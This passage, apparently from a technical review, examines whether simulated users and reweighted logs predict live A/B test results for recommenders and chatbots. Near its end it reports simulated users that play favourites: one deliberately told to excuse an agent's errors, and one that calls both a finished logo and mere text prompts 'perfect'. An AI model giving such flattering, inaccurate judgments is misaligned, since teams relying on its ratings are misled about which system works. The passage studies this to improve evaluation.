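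Logged data sometimes do better than this. Wang and colleagues found 94% agreement for the best Amazon search metrics, which is equivalent to a tau of 0.88.

### Nine chatbots and three levels of correlation

Simulated users could in principle avoid the popularity problem. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, October 2025) tested how well they rank chatbots, with mixed results. The study collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine AI assistants. In about half, the assistant tutored the participant on a maths problem. In the rest, it helped write a document such as an email or story. Participants rated each conversation from 1 to 10. They were not customers of a released product, so these ratings are a substitute for deployment results.

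For each conversation, the researchers gave a language model a profile of the participant and had it discuss the same task with the same assistant. A language model then rated the new conversation. The researchers compared simulated and human ratings for single conversations, groups of conversations, and whole assistants. Each group combined one assistant with one difficulty level or document type, which made 27 groups per task. The table shows the profile that did best at the group level for each task.

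| Task and level | Number of points | Spearman | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, conversations | 427 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Tutoring, groups | 27 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Tutoring, assistants | 9 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Documents, conversations | 459 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Documents, groups | 27 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Documents, assistants | 9 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

Ratings of single conversations are noisy. When two participants worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point 41.9% of the time. A simulator would need to know a great deal about the individual to predict such ratings closely. Averaging removes much of this noise, which is why the tutoring correlations rise from one level to the next.

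The right level for measuring rank correlation depends on the decision. A team choosing an assistant needs the correlation across assistants, but that uses only nine points, so a few swaps can change it a lot. Dou and colleagues emphasise the 27 groups, where adding a profile raised Spearman's rho for tutoring from 0.61 to 0.77. Across the nine assistants, the same change lowered it from 0.97 to 0.88. The simulator ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of assistants correctly without a profile and 31 with one. That difference is too small to show that profiles do harm, but it does not suggest that they help a team choose between assistants.

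The document results show the same pattern as simulator Y, with a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Spearman correlation of 0.37. Two small models, Phi-3 small and Phi-3 medium, had average human ratings of 7.45 and 5.92, while the other seven assistants all averaged between 8.45 and 8.82. A simulator that ranked the two Phi-3 models last, in the right order, and ranked the other seven at random would have an average Kendall's tau of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for the actual simulator.

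This may be due more to noise in the human ratings than to the simulator. Each assistant had 51 document conversations. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two assistants is about 0.3, nearly as large as the range of the top seven. When the simulation instead predicted ratings of the finished documents, Spearman's rho across the same nine assistants was 0.90. The human ratings of the top seven were about as close together there, so chance may have affected both results.

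Leakage may also have inflated the correlations. The researchers built each profile from the conversation whose rating they wanted to reproduce, and some profiles described how the participant expressed emotions such as frustration. A bad assistant may have caused that frustration, so the profile could reveal information about the rating. A team with an unreleased assistant would have to use profiles from conversations with other assistants, and the correlations might then be lower.

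### High correlations without any skill at predicting change

Pooling very different items can produce a high correlation for reasons unrelated to the choice between versions. Suppose a shop tests a new page design in five departments, and its simulator repeats the old purchase rates as its forecast for the new design.

| Department | Old design, live | Forecast for new design | New design, live |
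|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 20.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Books | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Clothes | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Electronics | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Furniture | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.33% |

Tau and rho between the forecasts and the new live rates are both exactly 1, and Pearson's correlation is above 0.99. These correlations are high because people buy groceries far more often than furniture, which the shop already knew. But the simulator predicted no change anywhere, so its forecasts can't help the shop decide where to use the new design.

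Pooling can also understate how well a simulator ranks designs. A simulator might correctly predict which design does better in every department but be far off on how often people buy furniture, which would lower its pooled correlation.

The remedy is to correlate predicted changes with actual changes, or to compare versions within each department and then combine the results. In the example, all the predicted changes are zero, so their correlation with the actual changes is undefined. A team that still wants the pooled figure should also calculate it for a forecast of no change, and count only the improvement over that baseline.

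In the document results of Dou and colleagues, Spearman's rho was 0.70 across the groups and 0.37 across the assistants. Noise should make the correlation across groups the lower of the two, because each group averages over fewer conversations. Pooling may explain the difference, because the groups also differ in document type, and simulated and real users may have agreed more about which types went well than about which assistants were good. Correlating the nine assistants separately within each document type would test this. Pooling may also have raised the correlation of 0.91 between Williams and colleagues' forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour and the rates after release, since some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others.

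## Reproducing the size of A/B test effects

Knowing which of two versions is better settles the choice only if they cost the same. Suppose the shop's version B needs a larger model that costs an extra $10,000 a month. The shop has a million visitors a month and earns $5 per purchase, so B's true gain of 0.08 percentage points brings 800 more purchases, worth $4,000. Simulator X correctly ranks B higher but predicts a gain of 2 percentage points, worth $100,000. If the shop relied on that prediction, it would adopt B and lose $6,000 a month. The size of a harm matters too, since a team might accept a small drop in clicks in return for fewer complaints but refuse a large one.

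### Four measures of size

For each past comparison $i$, let $\hat{s}_i$ be the simulated effect, $\tau_i$ the true effect on live users, and $\hat{\tau}_i$ the effect that the A/B test measured, with standard error $\hat{\sigma}_i$.

The correlation of effects is Pearson's correlation between $\hat{s}_i$ and $\hat{\tau}_i$ over all comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used it to check interleaving against A/B tests at Airbnb. The correlation shows whether larger simulated effects go with larger live ones, but it stays the same if every simulated effect is ten times too large or three points too high.

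A regression slope reveals the first of those faults. It is the number $b$ in the line that best predicts live effects from simulated ones:

$$\hat{\tau}_i \approx a + b\,\hat{s}_i$$

If a simulator reproduces effect sizes accurately, $b$ is near 1 and $a$ is near 0. If $b$ is 0.1, the live difference between two changes is on average a tenth of the simulated difference. Noise in the simulated effects biases the estimate of $b$ towards zero, while noise in the live tests only makes the estimate less certain.

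The effect ratio, $\hat{s}_i/\hat{\tau}_i$, can be computed from a single comparison. It is unstable when the live effect is small relative to its standard error, because a slightly different sample of users could double the ratio or turn it negative.

The fourth measure is the average squared error. Even a perfect forecast would miss the measured live effect by that test's sampling error, so Hut and Masoero subtract the expected contribution of this noise:

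$$\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left[(\hat{s}_i-\hat{\tau}_i)^2-\hat{\sigma}_i^2\right]$$

This works because the gap between forecast and measurement is the sum of the forecast's error, $(\hat{s}_i-\tau_i)$, and the live test's noise, $(\tau_i-\hat{\tau}_i)$. If the two are independent, the expected squared gap is the squared error against the truth plus the variance of the live estimate. The corrected figure can be negative by chance when forecasts are very good. It is too low if results leaked into the simulator, because the forecasts then share the live test's noise.

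The measures can disagree sharply. In this invented example, four changes have true effects of +2, +1, 0 and −1 points, measured without noise:

| Forecast | Predicted effects | Correlation | Slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too large | +20, +10, 0, −10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 121.5 |
| Three points too high | +5, +4, +3, +2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Roughly right | +1, +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.44 |
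| No effect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | undefined | 1.5 |

The two forecasts with perfect correlations have larger errors than a forecast of no effect. But a team with enough past comparisons could correct both by fitting $a$ and $b$, so a forecast with a high correlation and a poor slope is still useful. Fitting can correct much less of the error when the correlation is low.

On the 67 Amazon marketing tests, the uncorrected simulator had a noise-corrected squared error of 0.0222, with a standard error of 0.0108. The square root of that error is about 0.15, while the average absolute error was only 0.089. These two figures would be much closer if the errors were normally distributed, so a few very large misses probably account for much of the squared error.

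### Importance weighting

Before language models could play shoppers, companies estimated effect sizes from logs. The basic method, importance weighting, gives each logged outcome more or less influence according to how often the new system would have made the same recommendation. If the log holds $n$ displays, and display $i$ showed recommendation $a_i$ in context $x_i$ (the user and the page) with outcome $r_i$, the estimate for the new system is

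$$\hat{V}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a system makes that recommendation in that context.

Suppose a banner has room for one product. The old system shows a kettle 80% of the time and a lamp 20% of the time, and the new system would reverse these shares. In 1,000 logged displays, the kettle got 16 clicks from 800 and the lamp got 10 from 200. A kettle click has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a lamp click 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted total is $16 \times 0.25 + 10 \times 4 = 44$ clicks, so the method predicts a click rate of 4.4% for the new system, compared with the old system's 2.6%.

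The method requires an old system that chooses partly at random, records the probability of each choice, and has some chance of showing anything the new system might show. When these conditions hold, the estimate is right on average.

It can still be very noisy. The effective sample size, which Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, use as a warning sign, is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

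The effective sample size equals $n$ when all weights are the same, and approaches 1 when a single display has nearly all the weight. In the banner example it is 308, so the 1,000 displays carry about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones.

Ranked lists make this much worse. With $M$ eligible products and $K$ places, there are $K!\binom{M}{K}$ possible rankings. Choosing 5 of 100 products in order gives about 9 billion, so the log will contain most rankings once or not at all. If the systems fill the places one at a time, the ratios for each place also multiply. When the new system is ten times as likely as the old one to make each of the five choices in a logged list, that list has a weight of 100,000. In a log of a million displays whose other weights are all 0.9, this one list reduces the effective sample size to about 100.

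### Capping and normalising

The usual remedy is to cap the weights, replacing any weight above some limit $c$ with $c$. This limits the noise, but it also leaves part of the new system's expected reward out of the estimate. With a cap of 100, a click with a weight of 400 counts for only a quarter of what it should. The missing reward comes from recommendations that the new system makes much more often than the old one, which are the changes the team hoped would help.

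Gilotte and colleagues looked for a workable cap using data from a real A/B test at the advertising company Criteo, where the improvements of interest are around 1%. The noise was small enough only with a cap below 100, but guaranteeing a small enough bias required a cap above $10^{23}$. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the clicks lost to the cap were as valuable as possible. The actual bias may have been far smaller, but the team couldn't tell from the log.

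Normalising repairs part of the damage. Instead of dividing by the number of displays, it divides by the sum of the capped weights $\bar{w}_i$:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum \bar{w}_i r_i}{\sum \bar{w}_i}$$

If the cap removes 3% of the total weight, this scales the estimate up to compensate. It assumes that the missing recommendations would have done as well as the rest, which can fail badly when customers differ. Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which a new system shows more good deals to registered customers:

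| | Registered customers | Unknown customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of displays | 10% | 90% |
| Average reward, old system | 10 | 1 |
| Average reward, new system | 12 | 1 |
| Share of weight left after capping | 70% | 100% |

The old system earns $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ per display, and the new one would earn $0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.1$. The cap affects only registered customers, because only their recommendations changed much. The capped estimate is therefore $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.74$. Dividing it by the remaining weight, $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 = 0.97$, gives a normalised estimate of about 1.8.

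A change that would raise rewards by about 11% now looks like a loss of about 6%. The correction spread the missing 3% of weight over all customers, but all of it belonged to registered customers, who are worth about ten times as much as the others. Normalising within each group gives $0.7 \times 12 / 0.7 = 12$ for registered customers, 1 for the rest, and 2.1 overall, which is the right answer in this example.

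Gilotte and colleagues built two estimators on this idea. The piecewise version groups displays by their predicted reward, then normalises within each group. The pointwise version corrects each display separately. It samples rankings that the new system might produce for that user and page, works out how much of their weight the cap would remove, and scales the logged outcome up accordingly.

### Thirty-nine A/B tests at Criteo

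They then compared estimates from four estimators with the results of 39 past A/B tests, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations. The outcome measure was based on clicks, and the cap was 100. Each offline estimate used only data from the old system's users. Precision is the share of versions approved offline that also did better live. The false negative rate is the share of real improvements that the offline evaluation rejected.

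| Estimator | Correlation of effects | Precision | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 0.28 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.11 |
| Capped and normalised | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.11 |
| Piecewise | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.53 ± 0.11 | 0.28 ± 0.08 |
| Pointwise | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.16 ± 0.09 |

The ranges come from resampling the data and run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so 95% intervals would be about 1.5 times as wide, or roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for the pointwise estimator's correlation. All three normalised versions do much better than plain capping. Their order is less certain, although several of the tests involved changes like the one for registered customers, which supports the explanation for why local corrections help.

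Gilotte and colleagues attribute the capped estimator's negative correlation to its estimates always being too low, in an archive with more wins than losses. But a constant underestimate would leave the correlation unchanged, so the error probably grew with the size of the change to the recommendations. If larger changes also tended to do better in live tests, the estimator would have given its lowest scores to some of the best versions.

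A correlation of 0.49 means that the best estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in measured live effects. Noise in the A/B tests would have kept even a perfect forecaster's correlation below 1, but the study doesn't report how far below. It also doesn't report the share of versions that won live, which is the precision a team would get by approving everything. Approving everything would also produce no false negatives, so neither column is informative alone. The improvement from the first row to the last is still real, since approving more versions indiscriminately would reduce false negatives without doubling precision.

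Gilotte and colleagues argue that false negatives hurt a company much more than false positives. If a bad version passes the offline check, a live test exposes it within weeks. But a good version that fails the check is never tested, so the company loses its benefit for as long as it would have stayed in use. At the rates in the table, plain capping would discard about six of every ten real improvements, while the pointwise estimator would discard one or two.

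The argument assumes that a live test follows the offline one. If a team released versions based on the offline estimate alone, a false positive would last as long as a false negative. The argument also assumes that the team can run a live test on every version that passes offline, since otherwise each false positive takes a slot that a better version could have had.

### Later checks of reweighted logs

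The Criteo results are from 2018, and later work has changed both the estimators and how researchers check them. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) tested how well such estimators evaluate playlist shuffling on a music service. Its live evidence was one six-week A/B test of four algorithms, measured by skipped tracks and listening time.

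Reweighting positions instead of whole rankings can avoid enormous weights. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) shows that discounted cumulative gain, the basis of NDCG, can be interpreted as this kind of reweighting. If users see the eighth video in a feed 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time, a like for a video that moves from eighth to second place gets a weight of 4. The method assumes that a user's response to one video doesn't depend on the others in the list.

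The metric was checked on a short-video platform during a live experiment with over 40 million users. For likes and similar signals in the main feed, the metric's correlation with the live outcome was 0.98 under the old ranking and 0.91 under the new one. The normalised version, NDCG, had correlations of −0.91 and −0.80. These correlations compare daily levels over one week, so they may only reflect which days had more likes.

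Jeunen and colleagues also compared the two rankings on four kinds of response for each of five days. The offline and live differences generally had the same sign. But the team had chosen an experiment in which all 20 live differences were clear improvements, so picking the new ranking every time would also have been right. All 20 differences came from the same pair of rankings, so they count as one deployed comparison.

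In October 2026, Malmir and colleagues reported a harder test on advertising at Meta. Five candidate rankers and the existing one each served part of the live traffic. The log held no usable probabilities because auctions and business rules change what is shown after the ranking step. The team therefore trained a classifier to predict which ranker would have produced a given display, and calculated the weights from its predictions.

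They compared importance weighting with two other approaches. The direct method trains a model on the log to predict clicks, then averages its predictions for the ads that the new ranker would show. A doubly robust estimator starts with those predictions and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on logged displays. Gilotte and colleagues had left this method out, partly because clicks happen only about once in a thousand displays and are so hard to predict that the model would barely reduce the noise.

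| Method | Average error in click rate | Picked the best of five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Capped importance weighting | 4.1% | 24% |
| Direct | 14.1% | 36% |
| Direct, trained towards the candidates | 11.6% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, trained towards the candidates | 2.0% | 44% |

Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. Importance weighting had a much smaller error than the direct methods but was worse at picking the winner, probably because a click model's errors are similar for all the candidates and partly cancel out in a comparison, while noisy weights produce different errors for each one.

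The best two candidates were nearly tied. One of the direct methods put them only 0.15% apart on average, and their order switched in 24 of 50 random subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that this set of candidates needed a live test. Near-ties don't explain all of importance weighting's failures, though. Compared with the true best candidate, its choices lost about 3.6 times as many clicks as the doubly robust estimators' choices did. The percentages are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all 50 subsamples came from one experiment with one live winner.

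None of these studies repeats the Criteo comparison of effect sizes across dozens of separate A/B tests. Some researchers have instead used the same mathematics to make live A/B tests more precise. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses reweighting within the experiment. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) makes the errors in the two versions' estimates move together, so that more of the noise cancels when a team subtracts one estimate from the other. Both methods reduce the traffic a test needs, but they still expose users to the new version.

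### Simulated users and an archive of 55 tests

Simulated users need neither logged probabilities nor weights. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) present ContextSim, a simulator that gives each simulated user a daily schedule, which determines when, where and why that user opens the recommender. They checked it against 55 past A/B tests on a large food recommendation platform. For each real user in a test, they created a simulated one with only the information available before the test began. They then simulated every recommendation strategy and compared the average number of pages visited with the real average.

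ContextSim's results had a higher Spearman correlation with the live results than those of the other simulators in the study. But as Bougie and colleagues describe it, the correlation uses the level of page visits under each strategy, not the difference between strategies. As with the shop's five departments, it could be high only because some tests involved heavier users than others. Each test compared several strategies, so the same data could show whether simulated differences match real ones.

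Their second experiment bears more directly on decisions. They used several methods to choose settings for a recommender, deployed the choices, and measured how users responded. Users viewed a 0.521 share of recommended items with the original settings, 0.535 with settings chosen using NDCG, 0.561 with those chosen using an earlier simulator, and 0.589 with those chosen using ContextSim. The ContextSim settings therefore improved on the original by 13%, and average likes and satisfaction rose too. However, they report no confidence intervals, and unless users were randomly assigned to the four settings, a change of season or audience could explain part of the gain. The results also show only that the settings chosen using ContextSim worked well, and don't establish that it predicted how much they would help.

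### What one pair can establish

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared effect sizes, but for only one pair of ranking systems on a large Asian shopping platform. It tested eight simulators, each with the same 5,000 simulated users per version, and measured the change in clicks per product shown. Five of the simulators were small models trained on shopping behaviour. The others were the model those five were built on, without that training, and two general-purpose models from OpenAI.

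| Simulator | Simulated effect ÷ live effect |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B (untrained) | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| OPTD | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 |

All eight predicted the right direction, so they would all score the same on sign agreement, even though their predicted sizes differ by a factor of more than 500. GPT-6-Luna overshot the live effect by 115%, a larger error than the 100% it would have had by predicting no change. Hut and Masoero's general-purpose simulator also overshot.

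The closest simulator was OPTD, which Zhao and colleagues developed. They score simulators by how far the ratio is from 1, which gives OPTD an error of 0.287 and GPT-6-Sol an error of 0.576. This scale favours underestimates, because the error of a forecast with the right sign can't exceed 1 if the forecast is too low but has no limit if it is too high. The two simulators are closer in multiplicative terms, since OPTD's effect was too small by a factor of 1.40 and GPT-6-Sol's was too large by a factor of 1.58.

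Zhao and colleagues do not report the uncertainty in either the simulated or the live effect, and it could be substantial. If each simulated user saw 50 products and clicked on 5% of them, the simulated effect would have a standard error of at least 0.06 percentage points. If the live effect was 0.2 points, the ratio's standard error would be about 0.3, and 0.713 would be indistinguishable from a perfect score. The two versions were also shown to different groups of simulated users, so any chance imbalance between the groups affected all eight simulators. Showing both versions to every simulated user, as in the Amazon study, would have removed this imbalance.

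Luck could have produced a result this close. If the eight ratios had been random numbers between 0 and 2.2, at least one would have landed as near to 1 as OPTD's about 91% of the time. The chance is 26% for a single simulator named in advance, which is the fairer figure because the study set out to test OPTD.

One pair is better at exposing failures. Even with the assumed standard error of 0.3, ratios of 0.004 and 2.154 would be more than three standard errors from 1, so those two simulators need correcting before anyone relies on them for the size of an effect on this platform. But a single pair can't give a correlation or a slope, or show whether an error is stable. Multiplying OPTD's forecasts by 1.4 would make this one exactly right, but the simulator may not underestimate other changes by the same proportion.

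## Realistic behaviour and correct predictions are different things

A deployed comparison can take weeks and adds a single data point, so developers often use a quicker check, testing whether a simulator's users talk, click and complain as real users do. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) defines a simulator's validity as behaviour that matches observations of real users in similar situations. This resemblance is different from predictive validity, which is whether the simulator leads to correct conclusions about the systems under test, such as which of two versions is better.

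Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, separate the two mathematically. For resemblance, they compare how real and simulated users choose their next action in a conversation. For prediction, they take a measure $M$ of how well a system does, such as the share of users who complete their task, and require

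$$|M_{\text{real users}} - M_{\text{simulated users}}| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that the intended use can tolerate. They then ranked simulators by both standards on five sets of conversations, using two measures of resemblance. In six of the ten comparisons, the two rankings disagreed more than they agreed. This is weak evidence, because each ranking had only four simulators and a formula, not real users, decided which conversations had succeeded.

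### When errors cancel

Suppose two versions have true success rates $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and a simulator's estimates are off by $b_A$ and $b_B$. The simulated difference is

$$(\mu_B + b_B) - (\mu_A + b_A) = (\mu_B - \mu_A) + (b_B - b_A)$$

An error that hits both versions equally drops out. In this invented example, a shop compares two customer-service chatbots by the share of requests they resolve:

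| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Crude simulator | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Lifelike simulator | 61% | 64% | −3 points |

The crude simulator's customers all open with a stiff message containing their name, order number and request. Real customers don't write like that, but it makes the job easier for both chatbots by the same amount. The lifelike simulator's customers write in fragments, forget their order numbers and lose patience. But they forgive B's mistakes, perhaps because the same language model runs B and plays the customer. As a result, the lifelike simulator ranks the wrong chatbot higher.

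### People in place of the simulated customer

The most thorough measurements of resemblance use τ-bench, which tests language models as customer-service agents that can look up and change orders or flight bookings. A second language model plays a customer by following written instructions, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 paid participants. Three separate groups of people covered all 165 tasks with the same agent, and the team compared them with 31 language models playing the customer. Their similarity index averages six scores out of 100. One covers the agent's success rate, one covers the customer's ratings of the agent, and four cover behaviour. If a feature appears at rate $M$ in the simulation and $H$ among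 people, its behaviour score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. The best simulator scored 76.0 on the whole index, while the three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They supplied details before the agent asked for them, and they seldom complained. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. The simulators' ratings were also too positive. GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the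 agent had completed the task.

In these results, how closely a simulator resembles people is only weakly related to how accurately it predicts the success rate. The team measured prediction error by grouping tasks by difficulty and averaging the absolute gap between simulated and human success. Across the 31 simulators, the correlation between this error and the average of the four behaviour scores is only about −0.15, and it is close to zero without the least lifelike simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an error of 0.081, as small as the error between groups of people, yet its similarity index was only 60.3. This may be partly because the index includes features with no obvious bearing on the outcome, such as how often a customer uses a dash.

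A small experiment on 50 tasks provides similar evidence. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people, but the error in the success rate rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The instructions also made some behaviour less human, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of greater realism.

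Two months earlier, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had shown that results also depend on which model simulates the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that changes its simulating model between two evaluations could mistake such a jump for an improvement in its agent.

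The study also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen to span six levels of difficulty. The simulation underestimated American participants on the hardest tasks, where it never succeeded and they succeeded 30.8% of the time, but overestimated them on tasks where it succeeded in 60% of runs and they succeeded 39.0% of the time. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is an artefact, because the study used the same five simulated runs to sort tasks by difficulty and to measure the simulated success rate. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time, so fresh runs would probably have put the simulated rate for the hardest group above zero.

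The artefact can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the study compared every group with the same simulated runs. The average error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rate averaged 50.0%, which was close to the first group's 50.6% but more than 10 points above the second group's 39.4%. The gap between the two groups remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI.

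### From a wrong level to a wrong ranking

Each of these studies had people talk to only one agent. The results show that a simulator can overstate how often an agent succeeds, but they can't show whether it would rank two agents in the wrong order, because that depends on $b_B - b_A$.

There are reasons to expect that the errors won't cancel. Simulated customers who volunteer every detail help an agent that asks poor questions more than an agent that asks good ones. An agent that copes unusually well with different dialects gets no credit for it if every simulated customer writes standard English. Only measurement can show whether such effects are large enough to reverse a ranking. Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a second agent with five of their simulators, but not with people. They recommend having people try the competing agents on a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking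 holds.

*SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how the realism of simulated search-engine users relates to their rankings of retrieval systems. Four simulators chose new clicks on the result pages from real search sessions in two collections, TREC and AOL. The study scored the realism of the resulting sessions, then used each simulator to rank ten retrieval systems.

One realism test trains a classifier to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Its score is 0.5 if it can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can. The table sets this score beside the number of pairs of systems, out of 45, that each simulator put in the right order:

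| Simulator | Classifier, TREC | Correct pairs, TREC | Classifier, AOL | Correct pairs, AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks depend on position and relevance | 0.58 | 40 | 0.91 | 41 |
| As above, but may stop once satisfied | 0.77 | 41 | 0.82 | 45 |
| Clicks depend on position only | 0.75 | 21 | 0.92 | 24 |
| Imitates a language model's habits | 0.80 | 44 | 0.90 | 44 |

The position-only simulator ranks systems about as well as chance, because its simulated users click on a useless result as often as on a good one in the same position. Yet on the TREC sessions it was harder to distinguish from real users than two of the simulators that ranked the systems well. The fourth simulator, whose simulated users look further down the page and stay longer than real users do, was the easiest to distinguish from real users on TREC and gave the best ranking.

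Across both collections, five of the seven realism measures correlated with ranking agreement at 0.31 to 0.43 in absolute value, and more realism went with better rankings. The most strongly correlated measure compared how far down the page users clicked. The classifier's correlation was only 0.09. On AOL alone, the best measures reached 0.75, while on TREC alone, none of the distance measures correlated significantly.

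These figures rest on 48 data points, but the points are repeated runs of four simulators on two collections. With four independent simulators, unrelated scores would produce a correlation of at least 0.75, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The reference ranking also comes from relevance judgments, which are labels marking which documents answer a query, rather than from live use. Zerhoudi made the ten systems artificially by mixing those labels with random noise. Three of the simulators also take relevance into account when they click, so they probably agree more easily with this reference than with real users.

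### A simulator that plays favourites

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used a reference closer to live use. They ranked nine agents that build things such as web apps and games, based on how real users had reacted to each agent's work in about 1,000 sessions. Six simulators then replayed 351 other real sessions with the same agents. All scores are out of 100:

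| Simulator | Resemblance to users overall | Faithfulness to each user | Agreement with the real ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 79 | 74 | 57 |
| User profiles, Sonnet 5 | 87 | 83 | 47 |
| User profiles, Terra | 73 | 84 | 42 |
| User profiles, Luna | 72 | 78 | 40 |
| τ²-bench | 82 | 74 | 33 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 82 | 61 | 27 |

The simulator from SimulatorArena (Dou and colleagues) ranked agents most accurately, but it was not the most faithful to users overall or to individual users. Its Kendall's tau of 0.67 means it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, while the simulator that most resembled users overall ordered 26 correctly. That four-pair lead could easily be luck. Still, across the six simulators, resemblance to users overall has almost no correlation with the ranking score (about −0.06). Faithfulness to individual users has a correlation of 0.55, but this falls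 to about zero without MIMESIS-9B. Six simulators are too few to rule out a moderate link.

The same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so shared labelling errors may have raised the agreement. Unless users were assigned to agents at random, some agents may also have had easier requests or more patient users.

The team also deliberately created a biased simulator by telling simulated users to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback, while keeping each user's goal, requirements and writing style. This reduced agreement with the reference ranking by 0.04 in Kendall's tau. They tried three existing sets of simulator tests, and none reliably detected the bias. On one of their own realism measures, the mix of actions that users take, the biased simulation looked more like real users than the unbiased one did in about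 87% of comparisons.

Simulators can fail this way without being instructed to. In one replay, a simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, while another supplied only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Each reply is plausible on its own, and the fault appears only when we compare the two.

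### The case for checking realism anyway

Realism checks take little effort, and a team can run them before deploying a new version. Logs from the current version may contain thousands of sessions to compare with simulated ones, whereas the team might complete only a few comparisons in deployment each month. Realism also matters in itself if the system under test might detect simulated traffic and behave differently.

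Comparing simulated transcripts with real ones might also show why a prediction about a live test was wrong, which the wrong prediction alone rarely does. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that users simulated with Terra included code in their messages 3.46 times as often as real users, and in one replay the simulated user was fixing the agent's program for it. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They judged the agent alone to be at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations, but in only 24.5% of those with people. A team that relied on the simulation would spend too much effort on the agent's own errors and too little on misunderstandings with customers.

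A simulator doesn't have to pass every such check. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that an imperfect simulation can be useful, and that a perfect one would probably be as hard to build as human-level AI. But without outcomes to compare against, a team can't know which imperfections matter, and a higher realism score may not mean a better simulator. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues cut simulated conversations short, so that the simulated users left before inspecting the work properly, the overall resemblance score went up. The conversations had been longer than real ones, and cutting them brought their length closer to normal.

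When a team is choosing between versions, the most relevant behaviour is how users respond to differences in quality. The team can test a simulator for this by deliberately damaging a version and checking whether the simulated users behave differently. The position-only simulator would fail because it would produce the same clicks for a good ranking and a shuffled one. A simulator that passes can detect large faults, but it may still miss the differences between serious candidates for release, which are usually much smaller.

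## How many deployed comparisons are needed

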